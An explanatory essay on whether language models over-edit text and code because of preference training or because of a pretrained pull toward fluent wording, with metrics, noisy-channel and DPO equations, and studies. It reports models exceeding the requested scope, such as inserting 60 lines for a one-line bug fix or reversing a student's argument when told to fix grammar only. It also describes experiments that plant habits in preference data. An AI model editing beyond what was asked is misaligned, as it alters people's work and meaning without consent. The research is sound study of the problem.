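# Whether language models over-edit because of preference training or because of a pretrained pull toward fluent text

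## What over-editing is and how it is explained

Over-editing is the tendency of a language model to change more than a request requires when it corrects a text or a program. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) begins with a short Python function that has an off-by-one error in a boundary, which can be fixed by changing one line. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026, deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new lines validate the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Both patches pass the same five tests, so the specification required none of the extra code.

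The task does not require a rewrite that large. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 leading models, five times each. Among the models that passed all five times, the median patch ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines, and the newest releases did not consistently make smaller edits than the models they replaced.

The same thing happens in prose, where no test suite checks whether an edit has preserved the meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise student essays from 2021 with an expert's comments attached. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, told to fix only grammar, reversed the student's premise by writing that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" and added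 a condition about efficient implementation. The expert's comments may have prompted some of these changes, but they all went beyond the instruction.

### Minimal edits and fluency edits

Research on grammar correction has a longer history with the problem and calls it overcorrection. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) describes it as modifying grammatical text to make it more fluent, and also counts stray chatter such as an announcement that the corrected sentence follows. The field separates two kinds of correction, which an invented sentence can illustrate:

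- Source text: *Every weekend my brother go to the gym for stay healthy.*
- Minimal edit: *Every weekend my brother goes to the gym to stay healthy.*
- Fluency edit: *My brother hits the gym every weekend to keep fit.*

The minimal edit removes two errors and changes nothing else. The fluency edit removes the same errors but also reorders the sentence and replaces correct words. Bryant, Qorib and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Grammatical Error Correction*, that the line between the two is hard to draw because every fluent correction contains the minimal one. They also consider the fluent version more desirable.

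For language learners, there is a good argument against fluency edits. Davis, Caines and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting open-source and commercial language models for grammatical error correction*, cite annotation guidelines under which a correction should help learners say what they were trying to say. A learner who gets back a different sentence sees how to avoid the error but not how to fix it. Programmers also have reason to prefer small edits, because someone has to review every changed line and a rewrite can break behaviour that the tests do not cover. A fluency edit is therefore over-editing only if it goes beyond the request, which it does not when the user asked for a better paragraph.

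### How the problem shows up in scores

Benchmarks for grammar correction compare a system's edits with those of a human annotator. Precision (P) is the share of the system's edits that match the annotator's, and recall (R) is the share of the annotator's edits that the system made. The usual summary score, F0.5, combines them and gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = (1.25 × P × R) / (0.25 × P + R)

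If a system turns the sentence above into *Every weekend my brother goes to the gym to keep fit*, it has made both needed edits and one surplus edit, so its recall is 1, its precision is 0.67 and its F0.5 is 0.71. A system that changes only *go* to *goes* has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and a higher F0.5 of 0.83, even though it leaves one error uncorrected. F0.5 gives precision more weight than recall because, in software for learners, a wrong suggestion does more harm than a missed mistake.

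Over-editing thus appears as high recall with low precision, and chat models have had that profile from the start. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT or Grammarly?*, ran 100 sentences through the original ChatGPT and through GECToR, a specialised correction model. ChatGPT had 62.8% recall and 51.2% precision, while GECToR had 38.4% recall and 71.2% precision. In a hand check of 20 sentences, ChatGPT missed 3 errors and made 30 changes that were not in the reference correction, while GECToR missed 13 errors and made no such changes. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, found the same pattern in seven much newer models, with precision often below 45% when the prompt simply told the model to fix the errors.

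Another measure, the false positive rate, is the share of error-free sentences that a system changes. It isolates over-editing better than precision does, because any change to an error-free sentence is unnecessary. F0.5 cannot isolate over-editing because, as Bryant and colleagues note, a system whose edits are all wrong and a system that makes no edits both score zero.

For code, Zhu and colleagues use excess edit distance. They plant a bug in a working program, so the smallest known fix is simply the reversal of the bug. They then count the tokens (the words and symbols of the program) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to get from one version to another, and divide by the length of the longer version. If C is the corrupted program, G the known fix and M the model's answer, then

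excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

In a function of 100 tokens, a one-token fix has a distance of 0.01. A model that makes the same fix and adds 50 tokens of safety checks has a distance of 51/150, or 0.34, and an excess of 0.33. The measure largely agreed with the judgments of three experienced developers who compared 100 pairs of working patches. In 95% of the pairs that produced a clear majority, they found the patch with less excess easier to review.

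The grammar scores need more caution because they treat the annotator's correction as the only right one. *I like kiss you* can become *I like kissing you* or *I like to kiss you*, and a benchmark that lists only one counts the other as an error. Bryant and colleagues conclude that such scores often underestimate systems. Annotators also overlook mistakes. In *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch, Graliński and Dzienisiewicz (2025) had a Llama model clean up the spacing in the human corrections of three standard datasets. The model over-edited, changing more than spacing in 6 to 8% of the examples. The researchers checked these extra changes by hand and judged 72 to 81% of them to be necessary corrections that the annotators had missed.

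A low precision score therefore reflects both real over-editing and gaps in the reference, and a model that edits more is affected by more of those gaps. The code measure also has this problem, but less. Zhu and colleagues audited 100 working repairs with a high excess and found unnecessary edits in 82% of the cases they could decide; the rest were legitimate alternative fixes.

### What each stage of training teaches about editing

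Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. Companies rarely publish the details for their commercial models, but *Olmo 3* (2025) documents the whole sequence for an open family of models.

**Pretraining** comes first. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. Almost nothing in this stage concerns editing. The training produces a fluency prior, which means that the model gives a higher probability to wording that is common and well-formed in a given context, whatever the source text says. It also teaches some copying, since documents often quote and repeat themselves. The result is a base model, which continues text but has not yet learned to follow instructions. However, Olmo 3's base model was also trained on some instruction data, which its developers deliberately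 included in a further phase of 100 billion tokens called midtraining.

**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) trains the base model to imitate example answers to instructions, so what the model learns about editing at this stage depends entirely on those examples. If the answers to "fix this paragraph" are polished rewrites, the model learns to rewrite. If no example returns a correct text unchanged, the model gets no direct training in leaving correct text alone.

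**Preference training** uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these judgments, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as fine-tuning on the pairs themselves. Both methods train the model on judgments of finished answers, so it learns to preserve the source text only if those judgments favoured preservation.

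Preference training need not rely on human taste. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the answer from a large model automatically counts as better than the one from a small model. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. For the Instruct version, the developers also adjusted answer lengths in the pairs to encourage concise replies, so preference training can push a model towards shorter answers as well as longer ones.

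**Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks** replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as whether a program passes its tests. Without a penalty for size, a one-line patch and a 60-line patch that both pass earn the same reward, so this stage doesn't train the model to prefer the smaller one.

### Four explanations and what they predict

The pretraining explanation attributes over-editing to the fluency prior, the model's pretrained pull towards fluent text. When the model writes out a corrected text, it chooses at each token between copying the source and producing something more probable, and over many tokens the output drifts towards typical wording. In noisy-channel terms, plausibility outweighs fidelity to the input. Staruch and colleagues take roughly this view of overcorrection, although they also attribute it partly to the freedom that models gain from instruction tuning.

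According to the preference-training explanation, models rewrite because rewritten text was preferred in the comparisons used to train them. A visibly improved answer looks more helpful than one that only moves a comma, and the reward has no separate term for leaving text alone. Some evidence supports parts of this explanation. Davis and colleagues report two small studies in which human raters preferred the output of GPT models because it was more fluent, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that models trained on preference judgments give too much credit to surface features such as length and lists.

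There are two other possible explanations. The first is typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports earlier work in which annotators favoured answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the answers were equally correct. If that is right, preference training amplifies a pull that pretraining created. The second is that over-editing comes instead from supervised fine-tuning, where the example answers may have taught models to treat a request for a correction as a request for a rewrite.

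In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories, and all three shifted the prose in the same direction on each of 13 measures of style. Either kind of training could explain this, because models from the three companies share a great deal of pretraining text and probably had similar preference training too. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to vary one part of the training process, as in the four tests below.

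| Explanation | Base against tuned models | Fine-tuned against preference-trained models | Adding a preservation instruction | Retraining with a different reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Base models already drift towards fluent wording | Little difference | Smaller changes, same direction | Partial success; the drift returns on unfamiliar material |
| Preference training | Base models mostly keep the source; tuned models do not | A clear jump after preference training | Large reduction | A reward for small edits removes most of the habit |
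| Typicality bias | Some drift in base models, more in tuned ones | Preference training strengthens the existing drift | Smaller changes, same direction | Over-editing falls back to the base model's level |
| Training examples | The habit appears with the first tuning | Already present after fine-tuning | Depends on whether the examples included such instructions | Works, but so do better examples |

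Adding a preservation instruction, a sentence in the prompt that asks the model to keep as much of the source as possible, is the least useful test for distinguishing the four explanations, because all of them allow for some improvement. Comparing fine-tuned models with preference-trained ones is the most useful, but it requires access to the model between the two training stages, which few developers give.

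Where developers should spend effort depends on the cause of over-editing. If the cause is preference training, they should change the preference pairs or the reward. If it is the fluency prior, better pairs may not be enough, and it makes more sense to change decoding, the step that turns probabilities into text. One such method generates several corrections and keeps only the edits on which they agree. If the training examples are poor, developers need new ones, including some in which the right answer is the source text unchanged. And if a model can already edit minimally when instructed to, adding a sentence to the prompt takes far less work than any of these changes.

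## The case that pretraining is the cause

Over-editing is older than preference training. In the mid-2010s, the leading grammar correction systems treated the task as translating incorrect English into correct English. They were trained on corrected texts and large collections of ordinary prose, without human ratings of their output. Yet Bryant and colleagues list a tendency to replace correct phrases with more common ones among these systems' known weaknesses. One component of the systems scored how likely a sentence was, which favored common wording.

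According to the pretraining explanation, language models over-edit because pretraining pulls them toward fluent text. In the strongest version of this explanation, any system that weighs how likely a sentence is will sometimes replace rare but correct wording with common wording, whatever training comes afterwards.

### The noisy-channel score

The translation systems used the noisy channel model, which goes back to Claude Shannon's work on communication in 1948. The writer had a correct sentence *y* in mind, but something went wrong on the way to the page, and the result is the source text *x*. The corrector has only *x* and looks for the most probable *y*. By Bayes' rule,

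p(y | x) = p(x | y) × p(y) / p(x)

Since p(x) is the same for every candidate correction, it can't affect which one wins. Dropping it and taking logarithms gives

score(y) = log p(y) + log p(x | y)

The first term comes from a language model and measures how likely *y* is as a piece of text. The second comes from a distortion model and measures how likely someone who meant *y* is to write *x*. This second term keeps the output close to the source, because people mostly write what they mean.

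Now suppose that *x* was correct all along. The system still replaces it with some other sentence *y* if

log p(y) − log p(x) > log p(x | x) − log p(x | y)

The left side is the gain in fluency, and the right side is the penalty for assuming a slip that the writer never made. The system over-edits when the gain is larger than the penalty. Rare wording is most at risk because a low p(x) makes the gain large, while the penalty depends only on how similar the two sentences are. Dropping the first term would not help, because the system would then return every text unchanged, including its errors.

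### Two cities called Suzhou

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple yet Effective Training-free Prompt-free Approach to Chinese Spelling Correction*, built a system that works almost exactly this way. Most people type Chinese by entering a pronunciation and picking a character, so a typical spelling error is a wrong character that sounds right. For the first term, the researchers used base models from three open families, Baichuan2, Qwen1.5 and InternLM2. They gave the models no instruction, examples or source text, and used them only to get the probability of each next token given the output so far.

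The distortion model is a short list of probabilities that the researchers estimated from a small set of sentences with known errors. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how many times more probable a replacement must be than a correct character to be chosen over it.

| Relation between the written and the intended character | Probability | Advantage a replacement needs |
|---|---|---|
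| Identical | 0.962 | – |
| Same pronunciation, ignoring tone | 0.023 | 42 times |
| Similar pronunciation | 0.008 | 120 times |
| Similar shape | 0.004 | 240 times |

An advantage of 42 times sounds like good protection, but differences between common and rare words are often much larger. One of the test sentences is 小明想去宿州, "Xiaoming wants to go to Suzhou". The writer means a city in Anhui province. A much more famous Suzhou, written 苏州, lies in Jiangsu province. After "Xiaoming wants to go to", the language model gives the famous city a probability of 0.0039 and the other one 0.000003. The first characters of the two names differ only in tone, so they count as having the same pronunciation, and the second characters are identical. The comparison is therefore:

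- Advantage of the famous city in the language model: 0.0039 / 0.000003 = 1,300
- Advantage of the original in the distortion model: 0.962 / 0.023 = 41.8
- Overall: 1,300 / 41.8 = 31

The false correction is favored by a calculated ratio of about 31 to 1, and Zhou and colleagues report that their system did change the city. The sentence contained no error, and no rater had ever expressed a preference for Jiangsu.

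### How much protection the source needs

To reduce such changes, the researchers added a "faithfulness reward", which multiplies the distortion term by 1 + H. H measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. It is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, scaled from 0, when the model is certain, to 1, when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The idea is that when a language model is uncertain, its predictions provide little evidence of what the writer meant, so the source should count for more.

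In the Suzhou sentence, the original survives if

(1 + H) × ln 41.8 > ln 1,300

which requires H to be above about 0.92. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is the uncertainty of choosing among some 40,000 equally likely ones. "Xiaoming wants to go to" leaves many possibilities open, but surely not that many, so the reward would probably not have saved the original in the very example that Zhou and colleagues use to introduce it. Even at its maximum, the reward only protects a same-sounding word against a rival up to about 1,750 times as probable.

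This reward does help on average. The researchers tested Baichuan2 7B on three datasets with and without it, and with and without a second reward that favours longer tokens. The false positive rates below are calculated from the changes they report.

| Test sentences | No rewards | Length reward only | Faithfulness reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by learners of Chinese | 52.9% | 14.5% | 33.6% | 8.1% |
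| Novels | 38.5% | 24.8% | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Official documents | 10.1% | 0.4% | 3.4% | 1.3% |

In the novels, adding the faithfulness reward to the length reward raised the precision of individual character changes from 39.0% to 55.5% and lowered recall from 46.9% to 41.9%.

The first column overstates the effect of the fluency prior. The search procedure keeps only the best few partial sentences at each step. Without the length reward, sentences made of single-character tokens crowded out those with longer tokens, so the search could drop correct words before the system had properly compared them. The length reward fixes this, and in the learners' essays it removed most of the false positives by itself. The remaining false positives are better evidence for the pretraining explanation. They are most common in the novels, which have the most varied language, and least common in the formulaic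 official documents.

In one of two further experiments that separate the parts more clearly, the researchers removed the distortion probabilities and let the model pick the most likely token among those that sounded or looked like the source. The system then changed 90% of the correct sentences in the learners' essays, 96% in the novels and 53% in the official documents. This suggests the fluency prior is strong enough to rewrite most correct sentences when similarity is the only restriction.

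The other experiment varied the pretraining. A GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on about 5 billion characters of news, Wikipedia, forum posts and comments, changed 31.4% of the correct sentences from novels. A Qwen1.5 model less than a third of its size, but trained on far more text, changed 22.2%. Zhou and colleagues point out that the GPT-2 model's training text contained no novels. So pretraining affects how much a system over-edits, but more of it can reduce the problem, because a model trained on a wider range of text assigns low probability to fewer correct sentences.

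### What changes when the model can see the source

This argument may not apply to chatbots. In Zhou and colleagues' design, the language model isn't given the source text, so only the distortion model favors keeping 宿州, the word the writer typed. A chatbot asked to correct the sentence has 宿州 in its prompt. A model that copies well should then give the word a far higher probability than 0.000003, and the famous city's advantage could disappear.

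A later version of the system, described in *A Training-free LLM-based Approach to General Chinese Character Error Correction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), uses this. It adds a third term to the old score, the probability that the base model gives to the output when the prompt contains the source and a request to correct it. In the Suzhou example, the system would now keep the original if the prompted model gave it more than 31 times the probability of the edited version. With Qwen2.5 7B, the average result on eight spelling tests rose from 55.4 to 63.9. This measure combines precision and recall, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary changes, but including the source in the prompt evidently added information that the distortion model lacked.

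Including the source in the prompt does not end over-editing, though. In one comparison from the 2024 experiments, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 base model corrected sentences using an ordinary prompt with the source and ten examples, both correct and incorrect. The prompt also included an instruction to change as little as possible and return error-free sentences as they were. The model still changed 26.2% of the correct sentences in the learners' essays, 10.4% in social media posts and 9.9% in a mixed collection that included the novels. The system without access to the source changed 17.2%, 25.8% and 14.1%, respectively.

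This comparison shows a base model over-editing with the source in its context. It doesn't isolate the effect of having that text available, because only the blind system had the distortion model and both rewards to protect the source. Some of the prompted model's changes may also have been mistakes rather than moves towards common wording.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect pretraining to pull models toward common text. A language model's task is to find the output with the highest p(output | input). By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to p(input | output) times p(output), whether or not the model computes the two separately. If only one output fits the input, p(output) should make no difference. But the model's estimate of which outputs fit is imperfect, so several candidates keep some probability, and the more common ones have an advantage. The effect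 of p(output) therefore shrinks as the model gets better at the task, but never quite disappears.

The researchers tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the rot-13 cipher, which shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so each coded message has exactly one correct reading. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly, but only 13% of sentences with improbable, scrambled wording. In another test, the researchers changed one word of an ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely one before encoding it. Both models produced the likely word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", and a plan to collaborate with otters as a plan to collaborate with others.

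With a rarer cipher that shifts letters by ten places, GPT-4 sometimes produced a famous quotation instead of the decoded message. This fits the theory well, because GPT-4 was less able to decode this cipher and so relied more on the prior. But decoding is much harder than copying, and both models were tuned, so the experiment can't show whether the pull came from pretraining alone.

### Tests of plain copying

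Copying is the most direct test, because the source text is in the prompt and the model has nothing to decode. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) collects tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One of them, Resisting Correction, asks a model to repeat a sentence exactly. The prompt gives two examples of correct repetition, then a sentence with something odd in it, such as "We suspect that larger language models will follow prios over directions". The test compares the probabilities the model gives to "prios" and "priors" as the next word.

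Small models usually chose the misspelling, as instructed, and larger ones failed more often. Most of the models had only been pretrained, so preference training can't explain the basic result. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models have a stronger prior for grammatical sentences, which is harder to override. Several model families partly recovered at their largest sizes, but only DeepMind's Chinchilla did better at its largest size than at its smallest.

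The effect was stronger in two model families further trained on human judgments, one from Anthropic that used RLHF and one from OpenAI that was trained on highly rated answers. This suggests that tuning can amplify an existing pull, which typicality bias would also explain. However, the Anthropic models were meant to receive input as dialogue, and this test did not use that format, which may have affected their results.

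*Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) tested eight Pythia base models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same tasks at eight points during pretraining on 300 billion tokens. Accuracy on Resisting Correction rose with both model size and training, and only the largest model got worse towards the end. If pretraining simply strengthened the fluency prior at the expense of copying, accuracy would have fallen steadily.

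A related task called Memo Trap did show the expected decline. It asks for a quotation with an unusual ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". The usual ending, "fonder", became harder to avoid with larger models and with longer training. In the other task, a model can copy "prios" from the sentence just above, but in Memo Trap it has to follow an instruction that describes the answer instead of completing a famous quotation. Pretraining evidently teaches models to copy as well as to write fluently, and which tendency is stronger depends on the task and the model.

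These results are old, and there is evidence that models can overcome the failure. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that one worked example in the prompt flattened or reversed the decline in Google's larger PaLM models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on Resisting Correction, and all three became more accurate as they reasoned for longer before answering. This suggests that extra reasoning can help a model override the prior and keep a misspelling.

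Current models still make copying errors, but these don't always come from a preference for fluent text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings made of two symbols, such as 0 and 1, and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. All three failed on a substantial share of the strings, and their accuracy on longer ones often fell well below 50%.

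Wen and colleagues attribute this to how models keep track of position. A model appears to copy by finding an earlier stretch that matches what it has just written and continuing with whatever came next. If the same stretch occurs many times, the model can easily continue from the wrong place. To test this, the researchers repeated a short block until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. Copies were less accurate when more blocks remained intact. A flipped symbol is also improbable in a regular pattern, so a pull towards the expected symbol could have contributed to the errors, but that expectation would have come from the string itself rather than from pretraining on fluent text.

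They also trained small language models with a position encoding that arranges text in rows and columns. After fine-tuning, these models copied better than models with the standard encoding. The change in architecture thus reduced the errors without changing what counted as fluent. The problem matters mainly in tables, configuration files and repetitive code, since ordinary prose rarely repeats itself as much.

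Copying tests also don't measure how a model decides whether an unusual word is a mistake or what the writer meant. Copying a sentence has only one right answer, but correcting it requires this decision, and the word's rarity is evidence of a mistake. A model that could copy 宿州 perfectly might still conclude that Xiaoming's friend had picked the wrong character. Perfect copying would therefore remove only part of the prior's influence on editing.

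Additions are harder to explain by pretraining. In the noisy-channel score, every extra token multiplies p(y) by a number below one. Ten extra tokens with a typical probability of one half make the whole output about 1,000 times less probable, so a search for the highest score would favor a one-line fix over the 60 lines that GPT-5.4 inserted. But a chat model writes one token at a time instead of searching for the most probable complete answer. Once it has begun a block that validates the input, it will probably finish the block. If published code often validates its input, pretraining could explain why the model began one. This mechanism differs from the one that moved Xiaoming to Jiangsu, and Zhou and colleagues' 2024 experiments cannot test it, because spelling correction requires the output to have the same number of characters as the source.

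## The case that preference training is the cause

The 60 lines that GPT-5.4 inserted to fix a one-line bug are easier to explain if training rewarded them. Someone comparing two working patches can see that one also validates its input and handles missing values. The extra lines create work later, when somebody has to review and maintain them.

Something similar happens with prose. Suppose a rater compares two corrections of the sentence about the brother and the gym. *Every weekend my brother goes to the gym to stay healthy* is correct, but *My brother hits the gym every weekend to keep fit* sounds more natural. The rater can see that improvement by reading the answer, but to see what the rewrite lost, they have to compare it with the source and guess whether the writer cared about the original wording. Few raters would notice a missing "perhaps" in a long essay. Even the writers may not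 mind much, since heavy users of a writing assistant reported that the text had less of their own voice but were no less satisfied.

The strongest version of the preference-training explanation starts from an imbalance in what raters notice. If they notice gains more reliably than losses, they will choose the more heavily edited answer slightly too often, even if they don't want a rewrite, and training on those choices will amplify the small bias until the model over-edits regularly.

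### From comparisons to a reward

Preference training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It assumes that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden quality score r(x, y), and that a rater's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

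RLHF and DPO both fit scores to raters' choices between answers. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores 0.2 higher than the other wins 55% of the time.

The formula treats each choice as noisy but unbiased evidence of quality. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that this assumption can hide a shared bias. If all raters favour a feature, the comparisons can't show whether it makes answers better or the raters simply like it, because both possibilities predict the same choices. So if raters keep choosing polished text, the developers have to decide for themselves whether users needed the polish.

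### From a reward to a habit

Developers then train the language model to produce answers with a high reward, but they penalize it for moving too far from a reference model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ, and a number β sets its strength. If π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model, training maximizes

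average r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The best possible solution has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1, so the tuned model's probability for an answer is proportional to the reference model's probability times exp(r/β).

Now let R be a rewrite of a text and M a version that leaves the text alone apart from the necessary fix. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z(x), and taking logarithms gives

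log [π*(R) / π*(M)] = log [π_ref(R) / π_ref(M)] + (r(R) − r(M)) / β

The log-odds of a rewrite over a minimal edit are the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by β. This also holds for all rewrites together against all minimal edits together, if the answers within each group have the same reward.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that the reference model's odds of rewriting are 1 to 4, the rewrite's reward is higher by 0.2, and β is 0.1. The new odds are

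(1/4) × exp(0.2 / 0.1) = 0.25 × 7.39 = 1.85

or about 1.85 to 1. The model used to rewrite 20% of the time and now does so 65% of the time, although raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula would choose the rewrite in only 55% of comparisons. The value of β is realistic: Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, used 0.1 in their DPO experiments. The table keeps β and the starting odds fixed and varies only the raters' choices.

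| Raters choose the rewrite | Reward difference | Share of rewrites after training |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.20 | 3% |
| 48% | −0.08 | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 65% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 94% |

These are the end points of ideal training, and real training runs usually stop short of them. But they show why a bias too small to notice in the data could still have a large effect on the model.

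In this explanation, over-editing depends on which answers raters choose, because preference training has no built-in tendency to produce rewrites. If raters chose the minimal edit slightly more often, the same procedure would almost eliminate rewriting. Staruch and colleagues mention a method called Edit-Wise Preference Optimization, which suits minimal-edit correction better than supervised fine-tuning does.

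The reward multiplies the reference model's existing probability of rewriting, so it can't produce much rewriting in a model that almost never rewrites. That is probably not an obstacle here, since Zhou and colleagues' prompted base model changed 26% of the correct sentences in learners' essays, which is not far from the odds in the example.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) break the reward down further. If the features that raters respond to are independent, the reward is a sum with one term for each feature. Over-editing would then result from a positive term for polish and a small or missing term for preserving the source. In practice the features are rarely independent, so it is hard to change one term without affecting the others.

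### Biases in raters and reward models

Research on these biases began with length. By 2023, researchers had found that longer answers tended to win in preference data, and that models trained on such data became wordier. Zhang and colleagues report that in about 50,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous answers, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. On another benchmark, where GPT-4 was the judge, they report averages of 325 and 239 words.

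Averages like these don't prove a bias, because longer answers may also contain more useful information. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared answers that contained one kind of formatting, such as bold text or emojis, with otherwise identical copies without it. An unbiased judge would choose each version about half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text in 89.5% of 200 pairs and the version with emojis in 87%. One open reward model gave the higher score to bold text in 95.5% of pairs but to emojis in only 15%. The comparisons it was trained on had a similar pattern, which suggests that reward models learn which formatting to favor from such data.

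A reward model can learn a bias toward a format from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed all answers with lists or bold text from a set of preference pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. That model favored lists in 51% of test pairs. They then added about 500 pairs in which the answer with a list won, equal to 0.7% of the data, and the new reward model favored lists in 77.5% of test pairs. Adding the same share of pairs favoring bold text raised the reward model's preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

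Language models trained with these reward models used more lists and bold text. The increase was larger with online methods, in which the model keeps generating new answers for the reward model to score. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to changing the format being easier than improving the content. If that also applies to editing, a model could more easily learn to add visible improvements than to find errors it had missed.

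*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares the preferences of reward models with those of people on five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers used 100 questions for each feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, the comparison was less likely to pick up side effects of rewriting itself. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the scores of four reward models.

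The reward models gave the higher score to the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and to the wordier version in 60.1%. Their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs across all five features, and in more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness. The rate was only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too. On average, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices but at −0.12 with people's.

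These results complicate the explanation that raters can't see what an edit has lost. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features when nothing else differed, but the reward models still scored answers with those features higher. The researchers trace this partly to the training data. For example, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, perhaps because it was better in other ways. A reward model that learns this correlation can reward jargon itself. In the same way, a reward model could give high scores to rewrites that raters wouldn't choose.

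The researchers also tried to correct the reward models. They started from pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and trained the reward models to keep scoring the winner higher. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement about vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points, but disagreement about lists and flattery rose by about four points each. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10 points. Scores on a general benchmark barely changed.

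Ferrara and colleagues found that human raters' preference for longer answers carried over to models trained on their judgments. In MultiPref, a public dataset of 30,847 judgments by 227 people, an answer at least one and a half times as long as its rival won with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. Answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, had almost the same advantage over unformatted ones, with log-odds of 0.98. After DPO on these judgments, the average answer grew from 289 to 385 tokens for a small Qwen model and from 310 to 378 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

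The Qwen model used Markdown in 58% of its answers before DPO and 62% afterwards, a difference within the noise between training runs. So two biases of equal strength in the same data had very different effects on what the model wrote. Even if raters clearly favored rewrites, we couldn't safely infer how much more a trained model would rewrite.

### Planting a habit in the training data

Researchers can show that preference data cause a habit by adding one to the data. Bhalla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the data from Olmo 3's instruction training. In one experiment, they rewrote about 5% of the example answers for supervised fine-tuning to mention goblins. For about 5% of the prompts in the preference data, they created new pairs in which the winning answer mentioned goblins and the losing one didn't. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers,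 in unrelated contexts, according to *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study.

Bhalla and colleagues also planted cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and a reluctance to take sides. They then repeated the DPO stage with changes meant to block each habit. One change subtracted a score for the trait from the reward. Most of the changes substantially reduced the habit they targeted. The goblin experiment shows that a small share of the training data can cause a general habit, and that changing only the preference stage can remove much of it.

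However, it doesn't show that preference training can create a habit by itself, because the researchers had planted the traits in both stages. They found this necessary because DPO alone would have required more aggressive settings, which made the model less capable. This fits the equation above, in which a reward has little effect on a behavior that the reference model almost never shows.

Ferrara and colleagues ended each answer with a name and simulated 60 raters, most of whom favored names associated with women and with Black people. The reference model used each kind of name about half the time, so any later imbalance had to come from preference training. DPO raised the share of the favored names to 96–99%. Adding a separate term for the raters' bias to the training formula removed 81–95% of that shift. Together, the two studies suggest that preference training is good at amplifying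 a behavior the model already shows but much worse at introducing a new one.

Unaltered preference data can have similar effects. In Bhalla and colleagues' experiments with the original Olmo 3 data, DPO made the model use more bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and em dashes. Filtering the relevant tokens out of the data or adjusting the reward brought these features back to roughly their earlier rates, mostly with little loss of accuracy. Comparing winning and losing answers before training also let the researchers predict which features of the model's answers would change. Their predictions explained 90% of the variation in the measured changes.

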